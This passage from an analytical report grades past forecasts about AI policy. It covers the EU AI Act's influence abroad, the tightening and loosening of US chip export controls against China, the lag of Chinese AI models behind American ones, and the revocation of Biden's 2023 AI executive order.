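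American states were more receptive than the federal government, as Siegmann and Anderljung had expected. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI systems in May 2024 and later postponed its start from February to June 2026. California, the state they had singled out, passed a law in September 2025 on the safety of the most advanced models. California's law has little in common with the EU's high-risk rules, but it overlaps somewhat with the EU's duties for general-purpose models.

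Siegmann and Anderljung warned that it is hard to tell EU influence from governments responding separately to the same problem, so similar laws don't prove that anyone copied the EU. Even if we count South Korea and Colorado as cases of influence, the AI Act had won few followers by December 2026. Siegmann and Anderljung's de jure prediction is a partial hit, and they were right to doubt that the effect would reach the US federal government. Csernatoni's prediction is a hit, but it was easy to get right because hardly any law becomes a comprehensive world standard on its own.

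The predicted de facto effect for high-risk systems has not happened so far, because companies don't yet have to follow the rules in Europe. This also counts against Engler, who was most confident about regulated products, where the rules now start in August 2028. He was right that the overall effect would be limited, but he expected this to happen because companies would not apply the rules to their non-European products, not because the EU would delay the rules. A de facto effect is most likely to have begun with general-purpose models, because developers train one expensive model and sell it everywhere. But most of the duties for these models concern documentation, which a company can supply in Europe without changing what it does elsewhere.

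Siegmann and Anderljung had counted the EU's high regulatory capacity, the condition that failed, among its advantages, and had written that a de facto effect might depend on competent enforcement. In June 2023, Bradford also explained why effective implementation of the act was vital, according to an interview summary on Project Syndicate's *Anu Bradford* page. Under this theory, forecasters needed to check whether the EU could implement its law on time. The EU's record with the GDPR was a poor guide to that, because companies could comply with most of the GDPR without waiting for technical standards.

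## US chip export controls: would they tighten, and would they last?

The US controls on AI chips tightened until April 2025, loosened under President Trump between May 2025 and January 2026, and tightened again in November 2026. Unlike the AI Act, the controls had no official calendar for forecasters to use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls and can change them by publishing a rule, without a vote in Congress. It also decides on individual licences, so it can allow more chip exports without changing the rule.

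### The gap in the October 2022 rule

Earlier controls had mostly targeted particular Chinese companies, such as Huawei. On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to all of China, along with some of the machines used to make them, and defined "advanced" by performance. Gregory Allen of CSIS testified to Congress that the rule had two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others.

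One limit was a processing power score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, scores 4,992 because it performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The other limit was a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. Transfer rates matter because developers train large models on many linked chips (Hetzner, 2023, *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*).

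A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by keeping a chip below one of them. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, versions of the A100 and the newer H100 with transfer rates below the threshold. Nvidia had a strong incentive because it had warned in August 2022 that new licence requirements put $400 million of quarterly sales to China at risk.

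The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the transfer-rate test, so data centre chips that scored 4,800 or more for processing power now needed a licence however slow their links were. BIS would normally refuse one for China. A second threshold, for processing power relative to chip size, covered some weaker chips. In a stock exchange filing on the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) listed the A800 and H800 among the chips affected, along with the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. The rule also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies and added licence requirements for countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

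By then the H800 had been on sale for nearly seven months, according to Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, a think-tank paper.

### Would the US bar the A800 by 10 November 2023?

In late June 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US government was considering new chip restrictions. Within two weeks, Good Judgment Open's *Before 10 November 2023, will the US impose new export restrictions* (2023) asked whether new rules would prohibit sales of the A800 to Chinese entities without a licence. It drew 51 forecasters, compared with an average of 187 for the site's older questions. The question closed No, although BIS had announced a rule covering the A800 more than three weeks before the deadline. The final crowd forecast of 10% therefore received a Brier score of 0.01.

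The result followed from the resolution criteria, under which a restriction counted only from the effective date of a published rule.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | The question opens |
| 17 October | BIS announces the rule |
| 23 October | The government tells Nvidia that the rule already applies to the A800 |
| 25 October | The rule appears in the Federal Register |
| 10 November | The question closes No |
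| 17 November | The published rule takes effect |

Companies had complained that the 2022 rule left them too little time to adapt, so BIS delayed most of the new rule by 30 days. It generally rejected longer delays because Chinese buyers could use the time to stockpile.

The delay lasted only six days for the A800. On 24 October, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it a day earlier that the requirement was "effective immediately" for its most powerful data centre chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) lists the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S. According to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*, Nvidia's finance chief wrote that the interim final rule itself was effective immediately.

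There was a case for Yes because from 23 October, 18 days before the deadline, Nvidia needed a licence to sell the A800 to China, which is what the question's title asked about. But No fits the criteria better, because they specified the effective date of the published rule, and a notice to one company doesn't change that date. Still, anyone who took the 10% forecast to mean that the A800 would stay on sale would have been badly misled. The same forecast would have scored 0.81 if the question had resolved Yes.

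The forecasters got the effective date right. This took careful reading but little foresight, because anyone could look up the date after 17 October. The remaining 10% probably reflected doubt about how Good Judgment would treat the notice to Nvidia.

Their earlier forecasts are more informative. The leading forecaster beat the median participant by 0.489 on the site's doubled Brier score. As with the question on the AI Act's publication, this means the median participant's average score was at least that high, or 0.244 without the doubling. A constant forecast of 49% for Yes would have scored about the same, so forecasters must have put the chance near 50% or higher for much of the four months. That looks reasonable in hindsight, since the rule came just a week after the deadline.

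### Five steps tighter, three looser, one tighter

The A800 decision fitted a pattern that lasted until April 2025:

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts AI chips above two thresholds | Tighter |
| October 2023 | BIS drops the transfer-rate test and covers more countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts fast memory chips and more chipmaking machines | Tighter |
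| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Tighter |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser |
| August 2025 | BIS approves the H20 for China | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS opens a route for sales of the more powerful H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access to chips | Tighter |

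The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, was the most ambitious of these. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes its three tiers. The United States and 18 partners could trade freely. Most other countries could obtain chips through approved data centres, up to a cap on total computing power. For China, Russia and North Korea, BIS would refuse licence applications by default. The rule also introduced the first US controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. These controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

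Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

President Trump at first tightened controls. In March 2025 his administration blacklisted dozens of Chinese entities, as CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* recounts. In April it required a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fall below the October 2023 thresholds. But by summer the controls had become part of trade negotiations. In July BIS withdrew a licence requirement it had imposed on chip-design software, after China agreed to resume exports of rare earth magnets. In August it approved the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, on condition that the US government received 15% of the proceeds. As the Congressional Research Service notes, former officials objected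 that Washington had previously refused to negotiate over export controls.

That month Trump also said he might allow a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest chip generation, with "30% to 50%" taken off, according to the Institute for Progress. In December he instead announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then its second-best AI chip, in exchange for 25% of the sales.

Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that Nvidia makes the payment through a 25% import tariff. Nvidia's manufacturer makes the chips in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings them into the United States, where an independent laboratory tests them and Nvidia pays the tariff. BIS then decides case by case whether to license their export to China, whereas it previously presumed it would refuse. Most chips that stay in the United States are exempt from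 the tariff. The arrangement may be illegal, because export control law bars fees "in connection with" licence applications and the Constitution bars taxes on exports.

### Few H200s reached China

American approval led to few sales at first. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government was now the obstacle. It didn't let in the first deliveries, for ByteDance and Tencent, until August, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

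Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). China had been refusing most deliveries. A Georgetown researcher quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) thought China preferred to build demand for its own chips.

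Nvidia announced the halt on 17 November, a day after BIS released a new rule on remote access. Chinese companies could rent the best American chips in data centres abroad, although they could not buy them. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) connects the rule with the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

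*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the most detailed account of the rule. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. "Large" means more than 12 million on BIS's measure of processing power, or about 2,400 A100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there would pass chips on. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

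By early December 2026 the ban on the most advanced chips had therefore outlasted a change of president, while the permission to sell the H200 had had little practical effect. It is harder to say whether the controls were tighter than in mid-2023. The H200 is more capable than the H800, so the best chip a Chinese company could buy with a licence had improved. But the H800 was a slightly modified version of Nvidia's best chip at the time, and the H200 is at least a generation behind the current one. A forecaster who predicted in 2023 that the controls would "tighten" would have needed to specify whether that referred to the capability of the chips China could buy or to how far they lagged behind Nvidia's best.

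### Questions about cloud computing, software and new controls

Renting chips was a known way around the controls long before the rule of November 2026. In January 2024, will_aldred (2024), in *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute*, asked Metaculus forecasters whether the government would restrict this access before 2025. It didn't, and the 48 participants' final forecast was 1%, for a Brier score of 0.0001. As with the European questions, a forecast made so late is weak evidence of foresight.

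The US also came close to acting by the deadline. The AI Diffusion Rule came about two weeks later and was partly an attempt to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through foreign cloud services. But the rule might not have counted even if it had come in time. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform run by the think tank, described the rule a few months later and wrote that the US had not implemented specific controls on cloud access. BIS introduced such controls in November 2026, though they concerned data centres in third countries. A bill to extend export controls to remote access more generally had passed only the House of Representatives.

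Metaculus' page for will_aldred's question also lists one on whether the US would enact export controls on some generative AI software before 2026. In about September 2025, forecasters gave this a 65% chance, which is odd because controls on model weights had been part of the regulations since January. They must have been unsure whether, under the question's criteria, weights counted as software and a rule that BIS refused to enforce counted as "enacted". The 65% forecast would get a Brier score of 0.12 if the answer was Yes and 0.42 if it was No. The forecasters who expected Washington to write such a rule were right, but BIS never began enforcing it.

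RAND's platform posted a broader question in 2025, when forecasters already knew who was president. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls* covered chips, cloud access and model weights, and required new controls to take effect between 1 May and 31 December 2025. The final forecast was 5% and the answer was No, for a score of 0.0025. The crowd had been far less sure in the spring. A participant's record in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows a consensus of 10% in December, 45 points lower than on 9 May, so the consensus on 9 May must have been 55%. A 55% forecast scores 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

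The forecasters had some excuse, because four days later BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule and promised a replacement, which could easily have arrived by December but took until November 2026. In the A800 case, by contrast, BIS moved about as fast as forecasters expected. In both cases, forecasters who understood the policy still had to guess when BIS would publish its rules.

The criteria also excluded any measure directed at a single country, so the answer would still have been No if BIS had banned every chip sale to China in the summer of 2025. The answer would be No whether the administration left the controls alone or relaxed them, and therefore didn't reflect the release of the H20 or the announcement on the H200, both of which fell within the question's eight months.

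### Did anyone foresee a Republican president loosening the controls?

All four platform questions asked about new or stricter controls, and none asked about relaxing them. The think tanks made few comparable predictions. CSIS included chip controls among its topics for 2024 but asked questions about policy without predicting its direction. Neither CSIS nor the crowds gave a probability that a Republican president would approve exports of better chips to China.

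This doesn't prove that everyone expected the controls only to tighten, since it was natural to ask about new restrictions when a newspaper had just reported that officials were considering them. Still, these forecasters estimated only the chance of tightening, and the largest surprise of the period was a loosening.

Forecasters in 2023 had good grounds to expect the controls to last. The first Trump administration had put Huawei and other Chinese technology companies on its blacklist, and in 2020 it extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. Biden then went further. Because both parties had tightened controls, a Republican victory seemed a much greater threat to American imitations of the AI Act than to the chip controls.

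There were also reasons to doubt that the controls would last. In 2018 Trump's Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying the Chinese phone maker ZTE, then lifted the ban within three months in return for a $1 billion fine. And because the controls work through licences, a president who wanted a trade deal could offer chips without asking Congress. A forecaster in late 2023 who gave a Republican victory a 50% chance, and a major relaxation after such a victory a 25% chance, would have put the chance of both at about 12%. That forecast would have been defensible, and far more useful than leaving the possibility out.

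Morrison Foerster considers the long-term trend since 2022 clear, with BIS expanding the controls "in fits and starts". Someone who relied on that trend would have correctly predicted the direction of six of the nine decisions in the table. But the three errors would have come in a row, and two of them would have been about the decisions to let Nvidia sell the H20 and the H200 to China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, the Institute for Security and Technology's assessment of the position in early 2026, reports that the government had not settled what the controls should ultimately achieve, which is a deeper problem for anyone extrapolating from the trend.

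Officials disagreed even about the rule that restored the trend. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Commerce Department's announcement of the rule, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with the text. The week before, the Treasury Secretary had accused Commerce of acting too late against Megaspeed, and Trump suggested that Commerce may have held back to protect relations with China, as Tang reported.

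## Would chip controls and censorship keep China's AI behind?

China's AI stayed behind America's, but by months rather than the years that well-informed writers spoke of in 2023. They blamed scarce chips, dependence on foreign research, censorship and the slow spread of technology through the Chinese economy. Much of this was true, and China is still short of chips, but these problems held back its models far less than the writers expected.

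### The case for a lag of years

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warned the US Senate that regulation could slow American companies and let China move faster. A month later, in the Foreign Affairs article *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) replied that China was too far behind for this to be a serious worry. Chinese researchers had told them that the country's large language models, the kind of AI that powers ChatGPT, were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. The three accepted this estimate and wrote that China trailed by "years, not months".

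They didn't predict how long the lag would last. They acknowledged that Chinese AI might "turn a corner", and concluded only that the country did not appear "poised to surge ahead". But they advised Congress to regulate, and laws take years to pass and apply, so their advice assumed that China would stay well behind for some time.

Ding gave a somewhat shorter estimate in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, an interview with the magazine Asterisk from the same month. He said Chinese labs had needed about a year and a half to two years to match GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

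Chips were one reason to expect the lag to persist. Chinese factories could only make chips several generations behind the best, so most labs relied on American ones. Toner, Xiao and Ding found 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese chips. The head of the Chinese AI company Megvii estimated that China had about 40,000 Nvidia A100 chips (Gordon, 2023, *Nvidia surges past $900B market value after forecast surprise*).

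Chinese labs also depended on research from abroad, which they mostly reproduced and adjusted, according to Toner, Xiao and Ding, so they would probably slow down if the leading foreign labs did. Ding had reviewed 26 Chinese models and found nothing like the training on human feedback that OpenAI had used to get from GPT-3 to ChatGPT. He thought commercial targets left the big Chinese companies less room to experiment. Their researchers also worked almost entirely with American open-source software.

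Censorship was a problem specific to China. Developers had only crude ways of stopping a model from discussing a subject, and the penalties for mistakes were severe, so Toner, Xiao and Ding expected Chinese companies to make their models more cautious and less useful. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine could be taken as a reference to the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Ding thought companies might focus on business software instead of public chatbots.

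Ding argued that China could build excellent models and still gain little from them if they did not spread through its economy, a process known as diffusion. In the late nineteenth century the United States invented little but was very good at putting European inventions to use. Ding thought China showed the opposite pattern, scoring highly on research spending but doing a mediocre job of getting businesses to adopt technologies such as cloud computing. About 100 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 400 in the United States.

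### The prediction that controls would backfire

The heads of two companies that sell to China predicted that the controls would make it self-reliant. In Bloomberg's *U.S. Sanctions Push China to Create Own Chip Tech* (2023), Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, said that Chinese companies would develop their own machines if they could not buy them. He said this would take time, "but ultimately they will get there". In May 2023, Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Financial Times that if China couldn't buy American chips, "they'll just build it themselves".

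The China Project's *U.S. semiconductor export controls might actually give China the edge* (2023) made a more cautious version of the same prediction in June, that the controls might push Chinese manufacturers to innovate and become industry leaders.

Nvidia and ASML both stood to lose sales, so their chief executives would probably have argued this whatever they believed. Someone interviewed for a piece posted by Tufts University also raises a good objection, that Beijing had pursued self-sufficiency before the controls because it knew how dependent it was. The controls therefore added little motive, while losing foreign tools and expertise would make it harder to catch up. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* judged that the American policy had set leading Chinese chip companies back by years.

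Both sides could be partly right, since China could make many more of its own chips and still not have enough.

### How far behind were Chinese models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the top model on the index was always American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, so the estimate of "at least two or three years" looks too long even for 2023. The researchers who gave it may have been judging by products such as Ernie Bot, Baidu's rival to ChatGPT, which made mistakes in basic maths.

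Many people first noticed how small the gap was on 20 January 2025, when the little-known company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in writing before it answers and whose weights anyone could download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of such models as the time between the first day a closed model on the market had reached the same score and the day the open model's weights became public. By this measure, R1 was 130 days behind. A month earlier, its predecessor V3 had come close to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a composite score of 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5 in a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

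The best Chinese open-weight model in late 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka puts it 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The lag also depends on what counts as a release. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Moonshot had opened the model to paying users on 23 October, which would make the lag 52 days.

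Other tests show a wider gap. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. The model looked only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

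CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some unpublished ones, which developers could not have trained on. In mathematics, V4 Pro was nearly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scoring 97% against 100% on one set of contest problems. But on an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, it scored 44% against 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly found open models 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro may therefore be more than three months behind.

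| Date | Whose estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | Chinese and American language models | At least 2–3 years |
| June 2023 | Ding | Time taken to match GPT-3 | 1.5–2 years |
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average |
| January 2025 | Raschka | DeepSeek's R1 at release | 130 days |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek's V4 Pro | About 8 months |
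| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

None of the later estimates comes near two years. If we read "years, not months" as a prediction, calling it partly correct is generous, because China did stay behind but by a much smaller margin. The conclusion that China wasn't poised to surge ahead was correct.

### Did the shortage of chips hold the models back?

China still has too few chips. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Moonshot planned to publish the weights a week later, which would let other companies run the model on their own machines.

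The shortage of computing power seems to have limited how many people Chinese companies could serve more than how good their models were. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4, which came out almost two years earlier, and roughly a ninetieth of its less certain estimate for Grok 3, an American model released a month after R1. Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that Chinese labs would be short of computing power, but they overestimated how much a lab needed to stay within a few months of the leaders once others had shown what was possible.

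Defenders of the controls argue, with good reason, that R1 didn't test them. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it reported training on about 2,000 H800s. Nvidia could sell those chips to China until BIS closed the gap in its rules in autumn 2023. A lab can use such chips for years after buying them, so a ban on new sales hurts it only later, once competitors have better ones.

This defence works for R1 but is weaker for later models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out three years after BIS closed the gap in its rules, and on Raschka's measure it was closer to the frontier at release than R1 had been. Other evidence fits the defence better. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest around R1's release, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag of open models at about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The controls also never became as strict as their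 supporters wanted. Nvidia could sell the weaker H20 without a licence until April 2025, and Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad until November 2026. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be if the United States had cut off both routes in 2022.

### Two Metaculus questions about Chinese computing

On 11 January 2024 Metaculus opened two questions about where Chinese companies would get their computing power. The first, *Will a Chinese firm make a large order* (2024), was whether a Chinese firm would place a large order for AI chips from the United States or its allies before 2027. The second, *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), was whether a Chinese company would train a frontier AI model on American cloud computing before 2025.

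| Question | Forecasters | Last forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Chinese order of US or allied AI chips before 2027? | 29 | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Chinese frontier model trained on US cloud computing before 2025? | 26 | 15% | No | 0.0225 |

On the chip order, the crowd did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which earns zero on Metaculus's baseline score. The crowd scored −11.3 over the whole time the question was open, equivalent to a constant forecast of about 46%. Individual forecasts varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 22% to 75%. Yes was the better bet even in January 2024, because Nvidia had already redesigned its chips once to keep selling to China within the rules, and Chinese labs badly wanted Nvidia's chips.

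The crowd did better on cloud computing, though not as well as its last forecast suggests. A constant forecast of about 34% would have earned the same baseline score, 40.4, and a Brier score of about 0.11. A forecast of one in three was reasonable because renting American chips was legal at the time, as Toner, Xiao and Ding had pointed out.

This question was conditional on a Chinese company training a frontier model before 2025. Metaculus normally annuls a conditional question if the condition isn't met, but it resolved this one No, so it apparently accepted that a Chinese company had trained a frontier model by the end of 2024. That was only eighteen months after Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that China was years behind.

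### Borrowed research, censorship and diffusion

The claim that American labs lead and Chinese labs follow has held up. The prediction that Chinese labs would slow down if American labs did remains untested, because American labs haven't slowed down. Following turned out to be less of a handicap than Toner, Xiao and Ding thought, since a follower can stay very close.

China's dependence on foreign technology also changed in a way they didn't foresee. In 2023 Ding said that open-source methods, which speed up the spread of a technology, weren't available to Chinese companies. By December 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's measure, almost twice as far behind as China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ding had also found no published Chinese language model trained with human feedback, and thought the practical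 know-how might be hard to pick up from papers. DeepSeek later trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, the broader family of methods that includes training with human feedback.

Censorship is as heavy as expected. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese, about as much as a version of R1, the most censored Chinese model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that companies would have to restrict their models, but the restrictions don't seem to have hurt the skills that benchmarks measure, such as mathematics and programming. The rush for Kimi subscriptions also counts against Ding's suggestion that companies might turn from the public to business customers.

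Benchmarks don't measure diffusion, because a model's test scores don't show whether factories and offices use it well. Cheap models should help. CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, and a company that downloads the weights doesn't have to depend on the developer's computers. But Ding worried about a shortage of ordinary engineers and slow adoption by businesses, and low prices and open weights don't remove those obstacles by themselves. If diffusion matters more than invention, as Ding argued, a three-month lag between the two countries' models is not the best guide to which country will benefit most from AI.

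### Did the controls speed up self-reliance?

Less than three months after Toner, Xiao and Ding's article, Huawei began selling a phone with an advanced chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made using a 7-nanometre process. American restrictions were supposed to keep China at about 14 nanometres, an older generation that fits less circuitry into the same space. CSIS reported that the chip raised doubts in Washington about whether the controls still worked, and that Chinese state media celebrated it as proof that the controls had failed.

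The phone showed that SMIC could make seven-nanometre chips, but not that it could make enough of them for AI. SMIC was still well behind the best factories, as Taiwan's TSMC had been producing chips of that generation since 2018. So the claim that Chinese factories were several generations behind was still true, but those who had expected the controls to stop them at 14 nanometres were wrong.

In May 2025 Huang called the controls a failure and said they had pushed companies such as Huawei to innovate faster, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO says US chip export controls on China are a ‘failure’* (2025). His strongest evidence came a year later, when the Chinese government turned away most of the H200s that Washington had agreed to let Nvidia sell. This suggests that the government did not expect to depend on Nvidia indefinitely. But it also meant accepting a chip shortage that had already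 affected Moonshot's customers.

Huang's prediction was partly correct. China built its own AI chips, but by December 2026 it could not make enough to meet demand. It is also unclear how much the controls contributed, because Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway. Wennink's prediction gets no grade, because no outcome could contradict the claim that China would "ultimately" succeed.

### Were the forecasters wrong, or misquoted?

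The 2025 post *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* appeared on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in careful reasoning and the dangers of AI. It listed predictions by prominent members and complained that they had confidently underestimated China and then failed to admit it. The post argued that this mattered because many of them wanted Western labs to pause AI development, and a pause looks much less attractive if Chinese labs are close behind.

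Those quoted included Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, who had said in a 2023 podcast that there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". He replied that only American companies were driving the race in 2023 and that others had joined since. He compared the criticism to using the 2008 recession to fault someone who said in 2006 that there was no recession.

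That defence is fair for a remark about the present, and Toner, Xiao and Ding could make it for their estimate too. But people also used such remarks to argue about what the West should do over the following years, which required the remarks to stay true for longer than a few months.

A commenter named Garrison objected that he had made no prediction and had only pointed out that a 793-page report to Congress contained no evidence for a commissioner's claim that China was racing to build artificial general intelligence. He conceded that part of a comment he had shared, by the writer Gwern, had not held up well after DeepSeek. He thought DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models were impressive but hadn't advanced the frontier. Another commenter defended the forecasts more broadly, arguing that China did lack computing power, that its government did value stability, and that everyone had expected it to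 follow quickly behind the United States.

The last part is hard to reconcile with "years, not months", but the author also went too far in saying that China had "obviously caught up", since even the most favorable measures put Chinese models months behind. One reply usefully distinguished two mistakes people had really made (thinking that Chinese AI was too far behind to matter and expecting it to be secretive) from the author's own theory that a Western pause would be pointless.

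Someone else recalled that almost nobody had heard of DeepSeek before V3. To predict its success, a forecaster would have had to say that some unknown Chinese lab would soon do something great. That excuses forecasters for not naming DeepSeek, but they could have forecast the gap between the two countries without naming any lab.

The author asked Garrison what evidence would change his mind about a Chinese "race". Garrison suggested a dramatic step, such as the government pooling a large share of the country's computing power in one project. The author thought this standard was too high, and they never agreed on a definition of a race. A claim such as "no Chinese model will come within a year of the best American one before 2026" would have avoided the dispute, and R1 would have proved it wrong.

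## The US executive order of 2023: would it survive, and would Congress act?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He had promised to cancel it, so its survival depended mostly on who won the 2024 election. Congress never replaced the order with a law, and by December 2026 the states had become the main regulators of AI in the United States.

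### What the order required

Most of the order's instructions were for the government itself. *By the Numbers* (2023), an analysis by the Stanford University institute HAI, counted 150 requirements for more than 50 federal agencies and other bodies. These included writing guidelines, conducting studies and hiring AI experts. About 72% had a deadline, and 94% of those deadlines fell within a year.

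The order's most important demand on companies was a duty to report. The Commerce Department had 90 days to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government their training plans, their protections for model weights and the results of their safety tests. Companies with very large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power. The duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about a fifth of that, so the duty applied mainly to models that companies had yet to build.

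The order based its reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some control over industry for national security. The order didn't require developers to get a licence, and it gave the government no new power to block a model.

A president can revoke an executive order by signing another one, whereas repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses of Congress and usually 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Tech Policy Press noted that a president can revoke orders immediately on taking office, and that Biden had rescinded six Trump-era measures on his first day.

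As early as November 2023, Stanford HAI suggested that Biden's deadlines were so tight partly because a new president might revoke the order. The law firm Clifford Chance's *AI Pulse Check* (2024), written just after the election, called this risk a "key vulnerability". More than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had asked Congress to protect one product of the order, the US AI Safety Institute, by writing it into law in 2024, but Congress did not do so.

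### What was the chance of revocation before the election?

On 19 January 2024, Metaculus opened *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), a question on whether the order would be revoked or materially amended before November 2028. The last forecast from its 31 participants was 88.5%, and the question resolved Yes, for a Brier score of 0.013.

By then Trump had won the election, and many people were predicting a quick repeal. Improve the News' *Will Trump Rescind Biden's 2023 AI Safety Order?* collects their statements. Three days after the vote, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond thought Trump would probably repeal the order on day one, and in December Oliver Roberts predicted a January repeal. Kalshi, a real-money prediction market, opened *Will Trump take down or change Biden’s AI order* (2024) only on 9 November, so it can't show what traders thought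 before the election either. If anything, 88.5% was too low, because Trump needed only a signature to keep his promise and had almost four years to do it. Some of the 31 participants may not have updated their forecasts.

A forecast from before the election had to combine two possible futures:

P(Yes) = P(Trump wins) × P(Yes if he wins) + P(Trump loses) × P(Yes if he loses)

Public estimates put the first number, Trump's chance of winning, at about even when the question opened. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 1/29/24* (2024) reported 50-50 odds on Metaculus and the betting site PredictIt, while Manifold favoured Biden and the betting site Polymarket favoured Trump. In late October, the polling analysts at 538 gave Trump a 53% chance and Kalshi gave him 62%, according to Fortune (2024).

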